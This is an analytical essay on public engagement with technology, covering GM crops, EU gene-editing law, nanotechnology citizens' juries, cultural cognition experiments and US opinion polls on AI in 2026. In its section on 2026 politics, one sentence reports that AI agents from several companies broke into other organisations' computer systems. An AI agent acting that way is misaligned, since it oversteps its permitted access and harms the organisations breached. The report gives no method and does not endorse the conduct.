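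This fits what happened in Britain in 1996, when people bought labelled tomato paste but objected to unlabelled soya. It also suggests that being able to refuse a product may matter more than when the discussion begins. Vermont's labels arrived twenty years after the first GM soya, and opinion there still changed.

### Gene editing in England and the EU

England and the EU have recently relaxed their rules for gene-edited plants, but not for the crops that started the dispute. Gene editing can change a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants fell under the same strict law as other GM crops. After the UK left the EU, a 2023 law created a simpler route to approval in England for edited plants whose changes breeders could have produced by traditional methods. The detailed rules took effect in November 2025 and don't require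 labels on food from these plants.

The European Parliament approved a similar law on 17 June 2026. It divides edited plants into two categories, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Plants with a limited number of changes that could have come about through conventional breeding are exempt from most of the GM rules. Plants with larger or more complex changes still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a label, and any member state may ban their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use either kind. The rules will apply after a two-year implementation period, according to OFI Magazine's *European Parliament passes landmark new genomic techniques regulation*.

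The EU has not changed its position on the older crops. A plant edited to tolerate weedkiller or to produce a known insecticide can't enter the first category, however small the edit. Nearly all existing GM crops have these traits. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, list such exclusions among the reform's remaining limitations, along with the lack of any comparable route for farm animals and microorganisms.

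Critics such as Meunier (2026), writing for the French campaign group Inf'OGM, object that companies will be able to sell plants in the first category without authorisation or risk assessment, and with labels only on the seed. Farmers will therefore know which crops are modified, but shoppers won't, as was the case with American soya in Europe in 1996. If European shoppers react calmly this time, the explanation that opposition came from a lack of choice will look weaker.

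### How fixed the views were

Ministers and members of parliament can pass a new law even if the public hasn't changed its mind, but polls suggest that concern in Europe has fallen. In a 2010 survey for the EU, 66 per cent of people said they worried about GM organisms in food. In 2019, 27 per cent chose GM ingredients as one of their main concerns about food. Much of this difference comes from the questions, because people rated each worry separately in 2010 and picked a few from a list in 2019. Still, the 2019 survey shows that GM food was no longer near the top of most people's worries.

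In the United States, opinion moved the other way for a time. The share of adults who told Pew that GM foods were worse for health than other foods rose from 39 per cent in 2016 to 49 per cent in 2018. These are large changes for a subject on which opinions are supposed to be fixed.

Berg's description fits the people who had fought over GM for years. Nearly half of those who returned a form in 2003 belonged to the implacable group, and 80 per cent of people who had been to a GM meeting before said the debate had not changed their views. Molly Jahn, a plant scientist at the American workshop, said that some of her fellow scientists were much the same, so hurt by the long argument that they could no longer discuss GM with an open mind.

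The wider public was never as firm in its views. In the summer of 2003, most British people had no settled view or didn't hold one strongly, and the 77 people in the separate groups changed their opinions within two weeks. The restrictions on GM crops have outlasted the majority against them, at least in Britain, where opposition had dropped to 36 per cent before the government announced its decision.

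## Nanotechnology: public engagement before a controversy

Governments were putting large sums into nanotechnology while Britain was still arguing about GM crops. The people in charge of the new technology feared the same reaction, so they decided to start talking to the public before a dispute began. Their effort is the closest thing to a deliberate trial of Berg's advice, although it began several years before he gave it.

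Materials can have unusual properties at the scale of atoms and molecules, and manufacturers use nanotechnology to make stain-resistant clothes, lighter sports equipment and better sunscreen. *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), a report by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, uses the plural "nanotechnologies" because the activities have only their tiny dimensions in common.

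The most famous fear was "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying robots turn all matter on Earth into copies of themselves. Joy's essay had helped spread this fear. A less dramatic worry was that breathing in very small particles might harm people.

### Britain's inquiry and citizens' jury

In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology's risks and the social and ethical questions it raised. *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*, a post on the physicist Richard Jones's blog Soft Machines, notes that the working group included a philosopher, a social scientist and a representative of an environmental organisation. The group also held two workshops with members of the public. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2007) later interviewed 24 people with a stake in the debate. Many of them saw the inquiry itself as upstream engagement,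 because its questions were broad and it involved many kinds of people.

The academies recommended properly funded public dialogue and a dedicated centre to study whether nanoparticles are toxic. The government agreed to the dialogue but not to the centre. According to Soft Machines' *Nanotechnology uncertainties and (missed) opportunities*, the government preferred to commission research through a committee of research councils and government departments. It published an outline of its dialogue programme in August 2005. *Outline programme on nanotechnologies*, a letter for the Royal Society (Taylor, 2005), welcomed the outline's aims but objected that it did not mention social and ethical issues.

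The best-known British exercise was NanoJury UK, held that summer. openDemocracy reports that the organisers picked the jurors at random and had them question expert witnesses. Greenpeace and a nanotechnology research centre in Cambridge were among the sponsors. According to IIED, a development research institute, the jury met over twelve weeks and spent the first six on a subject of its own choice. The jurors chose young people and exclusion, and heard from youth workers and senior police officers before turning to nanotechnology. One juror, a taxi driver from Halifax, said the word "nano" had meant nothing to them at first.

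The jurors saw promise in healthcare and renewable energy, and asked for better labels and safety testing. Four jurors presented recommendations in London in September. NanoJury UK (2005) lists the four recommendations they chose: health technologies that everyone could use without discrimination, clear communication, technology that brings jobs, and proper regulation of nanoparticles. None of these is hostile to the technology, and Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon concluded that scientists and companies need not fear that engagement will bring out only the public's worries. Soft Machines' *Nanojury UK* reports that Doug Parr of Greenpeace was a little disappointed and thought the recommendations did not do justice to the jurors' discussions.

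It is hard to find a policy that changed because of the jury. Jurors and scientists both wanted more work on safety, but when the Council for Science and Technology reviewed the government's progress after two years, the academies complained that the uncertainties about nanoparticles were as large as they had been in 2004 (the Royal Society's *CST* summarises their evidence). The Council was less critical of the government's record. It called several of the public exercises valuable, but said future ones "must be better connected to policy makers".

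### The American citizens' forum

The US law that funded nanotechnology research, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003, provides for public input and suggests citizens' panels and consensus conferences as methods. In a consensus conference, a method from Denmark, a small group of lay people studies a subject, questions experts and agrees on recommendations. Thirteen residents of Madison, Wisconsin, held one on nanotechnology over three Sundays in April 2005 (Madison Area Citizen Consensus Conference, 2005).

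The largest American exercise was the National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008, in which 74 people at six universities discussed using nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008, *National Citizens' Technology Forum*). They read 61 pages of background material, met for a weekend, talked online with one another and with experts for eighteen hours, then met for a second weekend to write their reports. All six groups doubted that existing regulation would work and wanted the public to know more. Five wanted research on treating disease to come before research on enhancement.

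The organisers also questioned the participants before and after the forum. Michael Cobb, a political scientist who helped to run it, reports in *Creating informed public opinion* (2011) that 55 per cent at first had no opinion on whether the benefits of using nanotechnology for human enhancement would exceed the risks. Afterwards only 3 per cent had no opinion, and both optimism and pessimism had become more common. The share who expected more benefit than risk rose from 23 to 46 per cent, and the share who expected more risk than benefit rose from 6 to 28 per cent.

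They also became more selective. Support for implants that detect disease early stayed at 89 per cent, while support for implants that send information between people's brains fell from 31 to 11 per cent. The participants learned a good deal, but their scores on a factual test did not predict their opinions or how those opinions changed, which is another problem for the deficit model.

The forum was an academic project funded by the National Science Foundation. Its organisers argued that its conclusions "deserve the attention of decision makers", but the forum had no formal role in any decision.

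### Kahan's experiment on first opinions

At the forum, similar numbers of undecided people moved in each direction. Dan Kahan had already run an experiment to test whether people's values would determine which direction they moved.

Polls had found that the few Americans who knew about nanotechnology liked it best, and many commentators inferred that others would come to like it as they learned more. Kahan and his colleagues suspected that the people who had learned about it first were unusual. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008), the working paper for a 2009 article in *Nature Nanotechnology*, found that 81 per cent of people familiar with the subject thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about guns, nuclear power and mad cow disease. Learning about nanotechnology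 can't have reduced those other worries, so something else probably explained both the group's interest in nanotechnology and its lack of worry.

To test the effect of information alone, the researchers surveyed 1,862 American adults online in December 2006. About 1,500 read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on its possible benefits and another on its possible risks. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits on a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks), with a midpoint of 2.5.

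The researchers had also measured values on two scales. One ran from individualist (wanting people and markets left alone) to communitarian (putting the group's interests first), and the other from hierarchical (respecting established authority) to egalitarian (resenting inequality). They predicted that information about nanotechnology would make egalitarian communitarians more worried about it. They expected hierarchical individualists to become more favourable, because this group admires business and dislikes reasons to restrict it.

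| Group | Average rating without information | Average rating with information |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The overall average hardly changed, but the gap between the groups reversed. Without information, egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable than hierarchical individualists, but with it they were 0.24 points less favourable. Everyone given information read the same balanced paragraphs, so better facts alone would not have prevented the split.

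The split in these averages is small, though. The two groups moved 0.32 points relative to each other on a scale three points wide, and both still thought on average that benefits outweighed risks. The 350 people who received information fell into groups of about ninety, and the researchers used one-sided statistical tests, which make it easier to confirm an effect in the predicted direction. The pattern also fits only half of the theory, which predicted that hierarchs would play down technological risks. Worry rose as much among hierarchical communitarians as among egalitarian ones, so individualism seems to explain most of the split.

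People with different values can also give different answers without being biased. The paragraph on benefits mentioned high-performance sporting goods and better skincare, and the one on risks mentioned invisible devices that might threaten privacy. Two people could believe both paragraphs and still disagree about whether better products are worth some loss of privacy.

### How balanced information can divide people

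Kahan and his colleagues call this process cultural cognition. It is a form of motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it supports a conclusion one wants to reach. Suppose Frank, who owns a small paint factory, and Nadia, who campaigns against pollution, read the same page about nanotechnology.

1. Each has a quick emotional reaction before weighing anything. Frank thinks of new products and Nadia thinks of chemical companies.
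2. The reaction affects how they read. Frank accepts the benefits at once and notices that the research on risks is inconclusive. Nadia notices the same gap in the research, but to her it means that companies are selling something nobody has tested.
3. Both finish with a firmer view than they started with, and each believes it came from the evidence.
4. They then look for more information in places they trust, and talk mostly to people who share their values. Frank hears more good news, and Nadia hears more bad news.

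Frank and Nadia now disagree more than they would have if neither had read the page. If most people react this way, an organiser who sends balanced leaflets to every household could start the dispute the leaflets were meant to prevent.

Kahan's experiment covered only the first three steps, and for only a few minutes. It measured polarisation but not entrenchment, because it didn't test whether the new opinions resisted further evidence. James Druckman and Toby Bolsen came closer to testing entrenchment in experiments published in the *Journal of Communication* in 2011. They followed opinions over time about GM food and about carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon with possible uses in energy. They compared plain arguments for or against each technology with arguments backed by a factual finding.

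Adding facts did little to make the arguments more persuasive, and facts influenced opinions no more than people's values did. Once people had formed a clear opinion, they interpreted new facts in its favour, which supports part of Berg's warning. But it also means that whoever reaches people first, with or without facts, may have an advantage that later evidence won't easily remove.

### Reducing the split

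Other studies suggest that how people learn about a new technology matters as much as when they do. Kahan and his colleagues ran a second experiment with about 1,600 American adults, this time attributing the arguments to invented experts. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) reports that participants tended to side with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, regardless of what that expert said about nanotechnology. When each side of the argument included experts with values like theirs, the views of people with different values moved closer together.

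In a third experiment, describing nanotechnology as a profitable way to clean up pollution did not reduce the split, though the researchers had hoped it would appeal to both sides. Telling people that nanotechnology could remove arsenic from drinking water made them think nanotechnology was more dangerous, apparently because the thought of arsenic alarmed them.

In *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, Bolsen and Druckman (2015) returned to carbon nanotubes, along with fracking for gas, using nationally representative American samples. They found that warning people in advance that someone might try to politicise the science weakened the effect of such attempts and made people pay more attention to scientific consensus. *Contested science* reports an experiment in which 354 people received balanced texts on nanotechnology and climate change. Those with more insight into how they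 interpret evidence were less likely to polarise. None of these studies repeats Kahan's first experiment exactly, but together they suggest that information divides people only under some conditions.

The review *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* lists the complaint that cultural cognition theory never clearly defines culture and confuses it with values, worldviews and political ideology. Kahan's data don't separate culture from political ideology, since the views of liberals and conservatives also diverged when they received information.

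### What happened when people talked

Deliberation is supposed to be better than reading alone because people have to answer one another. Pidgeon, Harthorn and colleagues (2009), in *Deliberating the risks of nanotechnologies for energy and health applications*, held four half-day workshops with the same format in the United States and Britain. Participants in both countries talked more about benefits than risks and thought highly of science. Their views depended much more on the application than on the country, and they preferred energy uses to health and human enhancement. If Britain's experience of BSE and GM food had left a general suspicion of new technology, it should have appeared in the British workshops, but there was little sign of it.

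Michael Cobb looked for polarisation at the American forum and found little. At five of the six sites, the group's average view of the risks and benefits either stayed the same or moved away from the side most members had started on. This is compatible with Kahan's findings, because Cobb tested whether each group would move further towards its majority's view, as critics of deliberation predict, while Kahan tested whether people with different values would move apart. Opinions became more varied at all but one of Cobb's sites, as they would if Kahan were right.

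They would also become more varied if people who began with no knowledge thought for themselves. To tell these explanations apart, the organisers would have had to compare how opinions changed among participants with different values. That would have been difficult because few Republicans applied, and only 9 per cent of those selected were Republicans, compared with 44 per cent who were Democrats. A month with trained facilitators and a range of experts may well prevent the split that Kahan saw, but no one has shown this with a group that included enough people from both sides.

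### Why nothing much happened

Kahan and Rejeski wrote in 2009 that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and GM organisms, though they did not think this inevitable. Nanotechnology did not follow that path. There were protests, and environmental extremists carried out a bombing campaign against nanotechnology researchers, but the wider public never joined in. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*, a 2010 review, still treated a public conflict as something that might happen, and *Contested science* later used nanotechnology as its less disputed topic.

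Engagement may have helped, but the exercises can't have calmed the public directly, because the Madison conference and the national forum together involved fewer than a hundred Americans. Any wider effect must have come through officials and companies that learned what people wanted and acted on it, and there is little record of that happening in Britain.

The dullness of products such as stain-resistant trousers may also help explain why nanotechnology caused little controversy, but it can't be the whole explanation, because GM soya was dull too and Europeans still opposed it. Unlike the trousers, soya is eaten, and GM soya arrived just after the BSE crisis.

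Lack of attention explains more of the lack of controversy. In Kahan's survey over 80 per cent of people had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, and later surveys found that this barely changed. Frank and Nadia can't divide over something they have never read about. The lack of controversy therefore does not refute Kahan's prediction, which was about what would happen as people learned more, because most people never did. It does not confirm Berg's advice about stopping opinions from hardening either, because most people barely had an opinion.

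The absence of a national dispute over nanotechnology is weak evidence that public engagement works, because most new technologies cause no such dispute. Suppose nanotechnology had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a dispute without engagement and, if engagement works, a 95 per cent chance with it. Someone who thought it equally likely that engagement works or does nothing should then raise their confidence that it works from 50 to only 51 per cent after seeing no dispute (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90)). If those chances had been 30 and 60 per cent, their confidence should rise to 67 per cent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how likely a dispute was without engagement, which nobody knows.

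A fair test would compare similar regions, some chosen at random to begin engagement earlier than others. Researchers would then have to wait for a safety scare, such as a report that a common sunscreen harms the lungs of factory workers, because without one there might be no controversy in any region.

The American forum could have allowed a cheaper test. More than 350 people applied, and the organisers chose 89, mainly to balance the groups. If they had chosen at random among applicants of similar background, those not chosen would have been a fair comparison group. The organisers could then have shown new evidence to the participants and the comparison group five years later, to see whether early deliberation keeps people open to changing their minds, at least among the sort of people who volunteer.

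### Maynard's argument about AI

Andrew Maynard worked on nanotechnology's risks for the American government in the early 2000s. In 2023 he and a co-author argued in *Nature Nanotechnology* and The Conversation that AI developers had not learned from nanotechnology's experience. They wrote that people in nanotechnology saw what had happened to GM crops and brought in critics, social scientists and campaigners early. These discussions led to partnerships and agreed standards that "laid the foundation for nanotechnology to thrive". With AI, by contrast, the White House was mainly consulting company chief executives, and Senate hearings favoured technical experts.

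Maynard, who saw much of this work from the inside, describes engagement that went beyond juries and forums. A campaigner who points out a danger while engineers are still writing a safety standard might prevent an accident that would have alarmed the public. A few hundred people could more plausibly affect a whole country this way than through a citizens' jury. However, the article gives no example of a danger that engagement caught, and the academies' complaint about nanoparticles suggests that some of the most important safety questions remained open for years.

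The case therefore proves little about what would happen if AI developers followed the same advice. Nanotechnology thrived after public engagement, but it might have thrived anyway, and most people never had to form an opinion of it. AI products such as chatbots already have the public's attention, so their developers can't expect people to ignore them.

Maynard's advice does not depend entirely on the absence of controversy, though. He and his co-author also argue that people who don't understand a technology's details can often understand its implications, and that they know things the experts don't. The forum gives this some support. Its members began with little knowledge of nanotechnology, and within a month they had distinguished implants that detect disease from implants that link brains, and had asked who could afford either.

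## Public opinion about AI, 2023 to 2026

Most Americans now have an opinion about AI, more often negative than positive, whereas most people never formed one about nanotechnology. Whether Berg's advice can still help depends on how firmly Americans hold their opinions about AI. Polls alone can't show this, though they can show whether opinion is polarised.

The negative mood is fairly recent, at least in print. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the 2009 Asilomar panel, studied New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016. They paid online workers to judge whether paragraphs about AI were optimistic or pessimistic and which hopes and fears they expressed. Discussion of AI increased sharply after 2009, and it was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout the period. Worries about ethics, jobs and losing control of AI grew in the later years, as did hopes for healthcare and education.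 Most of today's fears had appeared in the newspaper years before the public could use chatbots. Newspaper articles are only a rough guide to public opinion, since journalists often write about new products and quote the people who make them.

### More concerned than excited

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether AI's growing presence in everyday life leaves them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021, 37 per cent were more concerned. By August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, that share had risen to 52 per cent. It was 50 per cent in June 2025 (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). In June 2026, a survey of 3,488 adults found 52 per cent more concerned, 9 per cent more excited and 37 per cent equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). Nearly all of the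 rise came before the autumn of 2023, and the share has stayed about the same since, even though AI has developed considerably.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares Pew's question with four others, from Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, though the share of positive answers depended a good deal on the wording. When pollsters offered a middle answer, many people took it, and only 9 per cent gave the positive answer in both the Gallup and Pew surveys. When Quinnipiac asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34 per cent said more good.

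Smith (2026), in *Poll*, reported that 57 per cent of registered voters in an NBC News survey thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 34 per cent thought the opposite. Of the subjects covered in the survey, only Iran and the Democratic Party were less popular than AI.

Few people hold extreme views about AI, and nearly all of those who do are negative. In the Ipsos survey, 17 per cent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 per cent "extremely good". Strong concern about human survival is more common. When Quinnipiac asked in September 2026 how concerned people were that future AI could threaten it, 38 per cent said "very" and 35 per cent "somewhat". Roser concludes that 73 per cent of Americans believe there is such a risk. This is probably right, but Quinnipiac did not ask how large they think the risk is. People can be concerned about something they think is extremely unlikely,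 as a parent may be about kidnapping.

AI experts are far more hopeful than the public. In 2024, Pew asked more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 experts many of the same questions. It found the experts through AI conference programmes and published the comparison in 2025. Of the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public (The Next Web, 2026). LEAP's public sample was more optimistic than Pew's on a similar question, so the size of the gap depends on the survey.

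The public's pessimism also varied by subject. In the same survey, 44 per cent expected AI to improve medical care, but only 24 per cent expected it to improve education and 23 per cent expected it to improve how people do their jobs. Among the experts, 73 per cent were positive about AI's effect on jobs. A more recent Annenberg survey found that 57 per cent expected AI to benefit medical research, according to ScienceBlog.

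### Too fast, but compared with what?

Americans also tend to think that AI is developing too quickly. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. It found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

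A week earlier, CBS News had asked 2,051 adults what AI companies should do. The most common answer was to slow down (43 per cent), followed by keeping the present pace (37 per cent), stopping (12 per cent) and speeding up (7 per cent). *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) also reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people but are optimistic about AI's contribution to science.

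*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares these two polls with three others from the same year. The table shows the main part of each question and the share of respondents who said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Poll (2026) | Wording | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | "the use of artificial intelligence is moving too quickly, too slowly", or about right | 59% | 64% | 54% |
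| CBS News and YouGov, 16–18 September | What companies should do "with regard to the speed of A.I. research and development" | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Whether companies "should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", slow down until then, keep the current pace or move faster | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | "developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or about right | 64% | 76% | 54% |
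| The Economist and YouGov, 2–5 October | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% | 82% | 59% |

The polling company YouGov carried out two of these surveys less than three weeks apart, and their results differ by 16 percentage points. One survey sampled all adults and the other registered voters, but the questions also differed. The Economist's question was about the pace of AI, and the CBS question was about what American companies should do. Someone can think AI is advancing too quickly and still want American companies to carry on, because they expect Chinese companies to do so anyway.

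Quinnipiac's 77 per cent is the highest figure, and its question was the only one to link slowing down to safety tests. This link makes a halt sound temporary and gives a good reason for it. About 30 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to stop, compared with 12 per cent in the CBS poll the week before. If most people had a fixed view on halting AI, an extra clause shouldn't make this much difference. However, Quinnipiac and YouGov also recruit respondents differently, so a pollster would have to give each version to a random half of the same sample to be sure that the clause was responsible.

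Quinnipiac telephones random numbers, whereas YouGov surveys people who have signed up to take polls. Roser left out opt-in polls like YouGov's because they can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3 per cent did when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel. The sampling method probably can't explain the spread in the table, though, because the two YouGov polls differ so much from each other.

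### Republicans and Democrats change places

In Pew surveys from 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the parties were almost even, with 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats mainly concerned. A year later, 56 per cent of Democrats were mainly concerned, compared with 49 per cent of Republicans.

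The national level of worry about AI was almost the same in 2023 and 2025, so Republicans must have become less worried while Democrats became more worried, and the two changes cancelled out. A substantial number of people were changing their minds, although the total alone would suggest that opinion had settled in 2023.

The gap between the parties on the pace of AI seems to have widened faster. It was 10 points in the Fox News poll in January and between 22 and 27 points in the three polls from September and October that published party figures. In both the Fox and AP-NORC polls, 54 per cent of Republicans said AI was moving too fast, so most of the difference between those two polls comes from Democrats. The evidence is not conclusive, because Fox interviewed only registered voters and asked about the use of AI, not its development.

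YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a gap of similar size in September, when 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious". The gap on employment was smaller in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans, in which 61 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans were concerned about the threat to jobs (da Costa, in *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*).

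Americans have become more polarised about AI since 2025, but they started from near agreement. In most polls that ask, majorities of both parties still say AI is moving too fast. Republicans and Democrats also place similar importance on keeping AI under human control and on protecting workers, and about eight in ten adults call each aim extremely or very important. They disagree mostly about subjects that already divided them. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Republicans care more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats care more about harm to the environment.

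Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats while Joe Biden was in office, and Democrats have been more worried since Donald Trump returned. The change of president may be one reason for the switch. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, found that 44 per cent of the public trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47 per cent had little or no trust, with wide differences between the parties. In February 2026, Democrats were also more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to do this, which reversed the earlier pattern (Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026)).

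People who tell pollsters that they worry about AI may partly be expressing distrust of the people in charge of it. If so, the gap between Democrats and Republicans should narrow or reverse again when a Democrat becomes president. If Democrats are instead reacting to data centres' effects on the environment, or to the companies' growing wealth, the gap should remain. Researchers could find out sooner by telling a random half of their respondents what Trump has said about AI, then asking everyone whether companies should slow down. A larger party gap in the half that heard Trump's view would mean that he was influencing people's answers.

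Party leaders may have less influence than usual on opinion about AI, because many people trust neither party to handle it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent thought the Democrats would handle AI better, 21 per cent preferred the Republicans, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

### Data centres, a slowdown and the midterms

Three political disputes in 2026 gave Americans reasons to take sides. The most local was about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. *The AI Industry Has Acted So Badly* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that about three quarters of Americans told Gallup they opposed having one near their home. By then, Meta and Anthropic were running advertisements to improve the public's view of AI.

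Opposition to data centres is a poor measure of attitudes to AI. Far more people oppose data centres than feel more concerned than excited about AI, so many of the opponents must have mixed or positive feelings about AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may still object to a noisy building that raises their electricity bill, and advertising the benefits of AI doesn't address that objection.

During the summer, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems. In mid-September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other industry leaders called for slower progress in AI. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), an expert said that getting companies and countries to agree on a slowdown might be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

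Trump rejected the idea within days. He said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", and he blamed "negative forces" for raising the issue. Democratic candidates then attacked the administration's resistance to regulation in their campaigns for the November midterms. In the AP-NORC poll two weeks later, 31 per cent of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI and 67 per cent disapproved.

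Loyalty to Trump seems to explain at most a small part of the Republican result in the CBS poll, whose interviews began a few days after his remarks. In that poll, 41 per cent of Republicans wanted a slowdown or halt, compared with the 59 per cent who said in the Economist poll in early October that AI was advancing too quickly. Many Republicans therefore seem to have agreed that AI was moving too fast without wanting to slow it down. Democrats had no reason to follow Trump, but their figure was also lower in the CBS poll, at 68 per cent compared with 82, a difference of 14 points compared with 18 for Republicans.

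Data centres were an issue in several major races before the midterms, and in early November voters rejected them in nearly every ballot measure, as Constantin reported. These votes may make opposition last longer, because a town that has voted against a data centre has campaigners, a mailing list and a victory to defend. But people voted on particular buildings, so the results are weak evidence of what they think of AI in medicine or of a slowdown in research.

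All the national polls above took place before the election. When AP-NORC or Fox repeats its question, a fall in the share of Republicans who say AI is moving too fast would be the clearest sign that the campaign hardened positions along party lines.

### People who use AI and still worry

AI use has grown quickly. About half of American adults now use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily, yet more people expect AI to harm them and society than to help, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). This suggests that unfamiliarity alone does not explain the public's dislike of AI.

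Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, give the most detailed picture of people who both use AI and worry about it. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed 1,505 adults in May 2026, including 1,163 users of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and published the results in September. Some 65 per cent of adults had used such a model in the past week, up from 52 per cent in early 2025. Most were gloomy about its wider effects:

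- 69 per cent said AI would weaken human relationships "a lot" or "somewhat".
- 64 per cent thought AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, while 36 per cent thought it would free people to find greater purpose.
- 55 per cent were not confident that people would keep the ability to think critically, and 15 per cent were confident.

The users were much more positive about AI's effects on themselves. Some 42 per cent said AI had improved their own critical thinking, and 8 per cent said AI had made it worse. For creativity, the figures were 45 and 8 per cent. When they thought about AI, 45 per cent often felt curious and 13 per cent often felt anxious.

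People may be overrating themselves or underrating everyone else. Their experiences with AI were also mixed, with 39 per cent saying they were becoming too dependent on it for answers and 51 per cent saying they felt lazy at least some of the time when using it. But people can enjoy a tool and still fear what it will do to society. A translator who finds that AI saves them hours each week may conclude that their clients will soon not need a translator, and so worry more as they use it more.

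Several comparisons suggest that groups that use AI more also worry about it more. According to da Costa, half of college graduates regularly use AI tools, and graduates are also the most worried about losing jobs to AI. McClain (2026) reports in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. In June 2026, 55 per cent of adults under 30 were mainly concerned about AI, the first time a majority had been (Pew Research Center, 2026).

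Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern it called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). In Pew's 2025 international survey, Americans were more concerned than people in many of the 24 other countries. Only 16 per cent of South Koreans were mainly concerned, although South Korea is wealthy and technologically advanced.

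These comparisons between countries can't show that using AI makes people worry. Suppose that 60 per cent of people in one country use AI, and 50 per cent of users and 60 per cent of non-users are worried. In another country, 20 per cent use it, and 20 per cent of users and 30 per cent of non-users are worried. Overall, 54 per cent are worried in the first country and 28 per cent in the second. The country with more users is more worried, but in both countries users worry less than non-users. The difference between the countries comes from something else, such as how their newspapers write about AI or how secure people's jobs are.

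To measure the effect of use, researchers would have to give free access and training to a random sample of people who don't yet use AI, then compare their attitudes with those of the rest several months later. National trends already rule out a strong version of the familiarity argument, because use has grown substantially since 2024 and the public has not become more positive.

### What warnings do to opinion

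Experiments come closer than polls to testing entrenchment. Researchers have used them to study warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. Some critics argue that such warnings distract the public from harm AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. They assume that people have a limited amount of concern, so worrying more about extinction means worrying less about everything else.

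*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read randomly assigned news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich statement that public debate about the two kinds of risk shouldn't be "either-or".

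This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed supply of worry, but weaker evidence about public debate as a whole. People can say they are very concerned about every item on a list, but a newspaper has only one front page and a parliamentary committee may have time for only one bill on AI. If the risk of extinction took up that space and time, politicians could do less about discrimination even if the public remained just as concerned about it.

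The experiments also suggest that people's views on catastrophe were not yet firm, since a few headlines shifted them. However, the effect may have faded quickly, and a single message can change people's answers more easily when nobody is arguing against it. An average effect can also hide opposite reactions among people with different values, which theories of motivated reasoning would predict.

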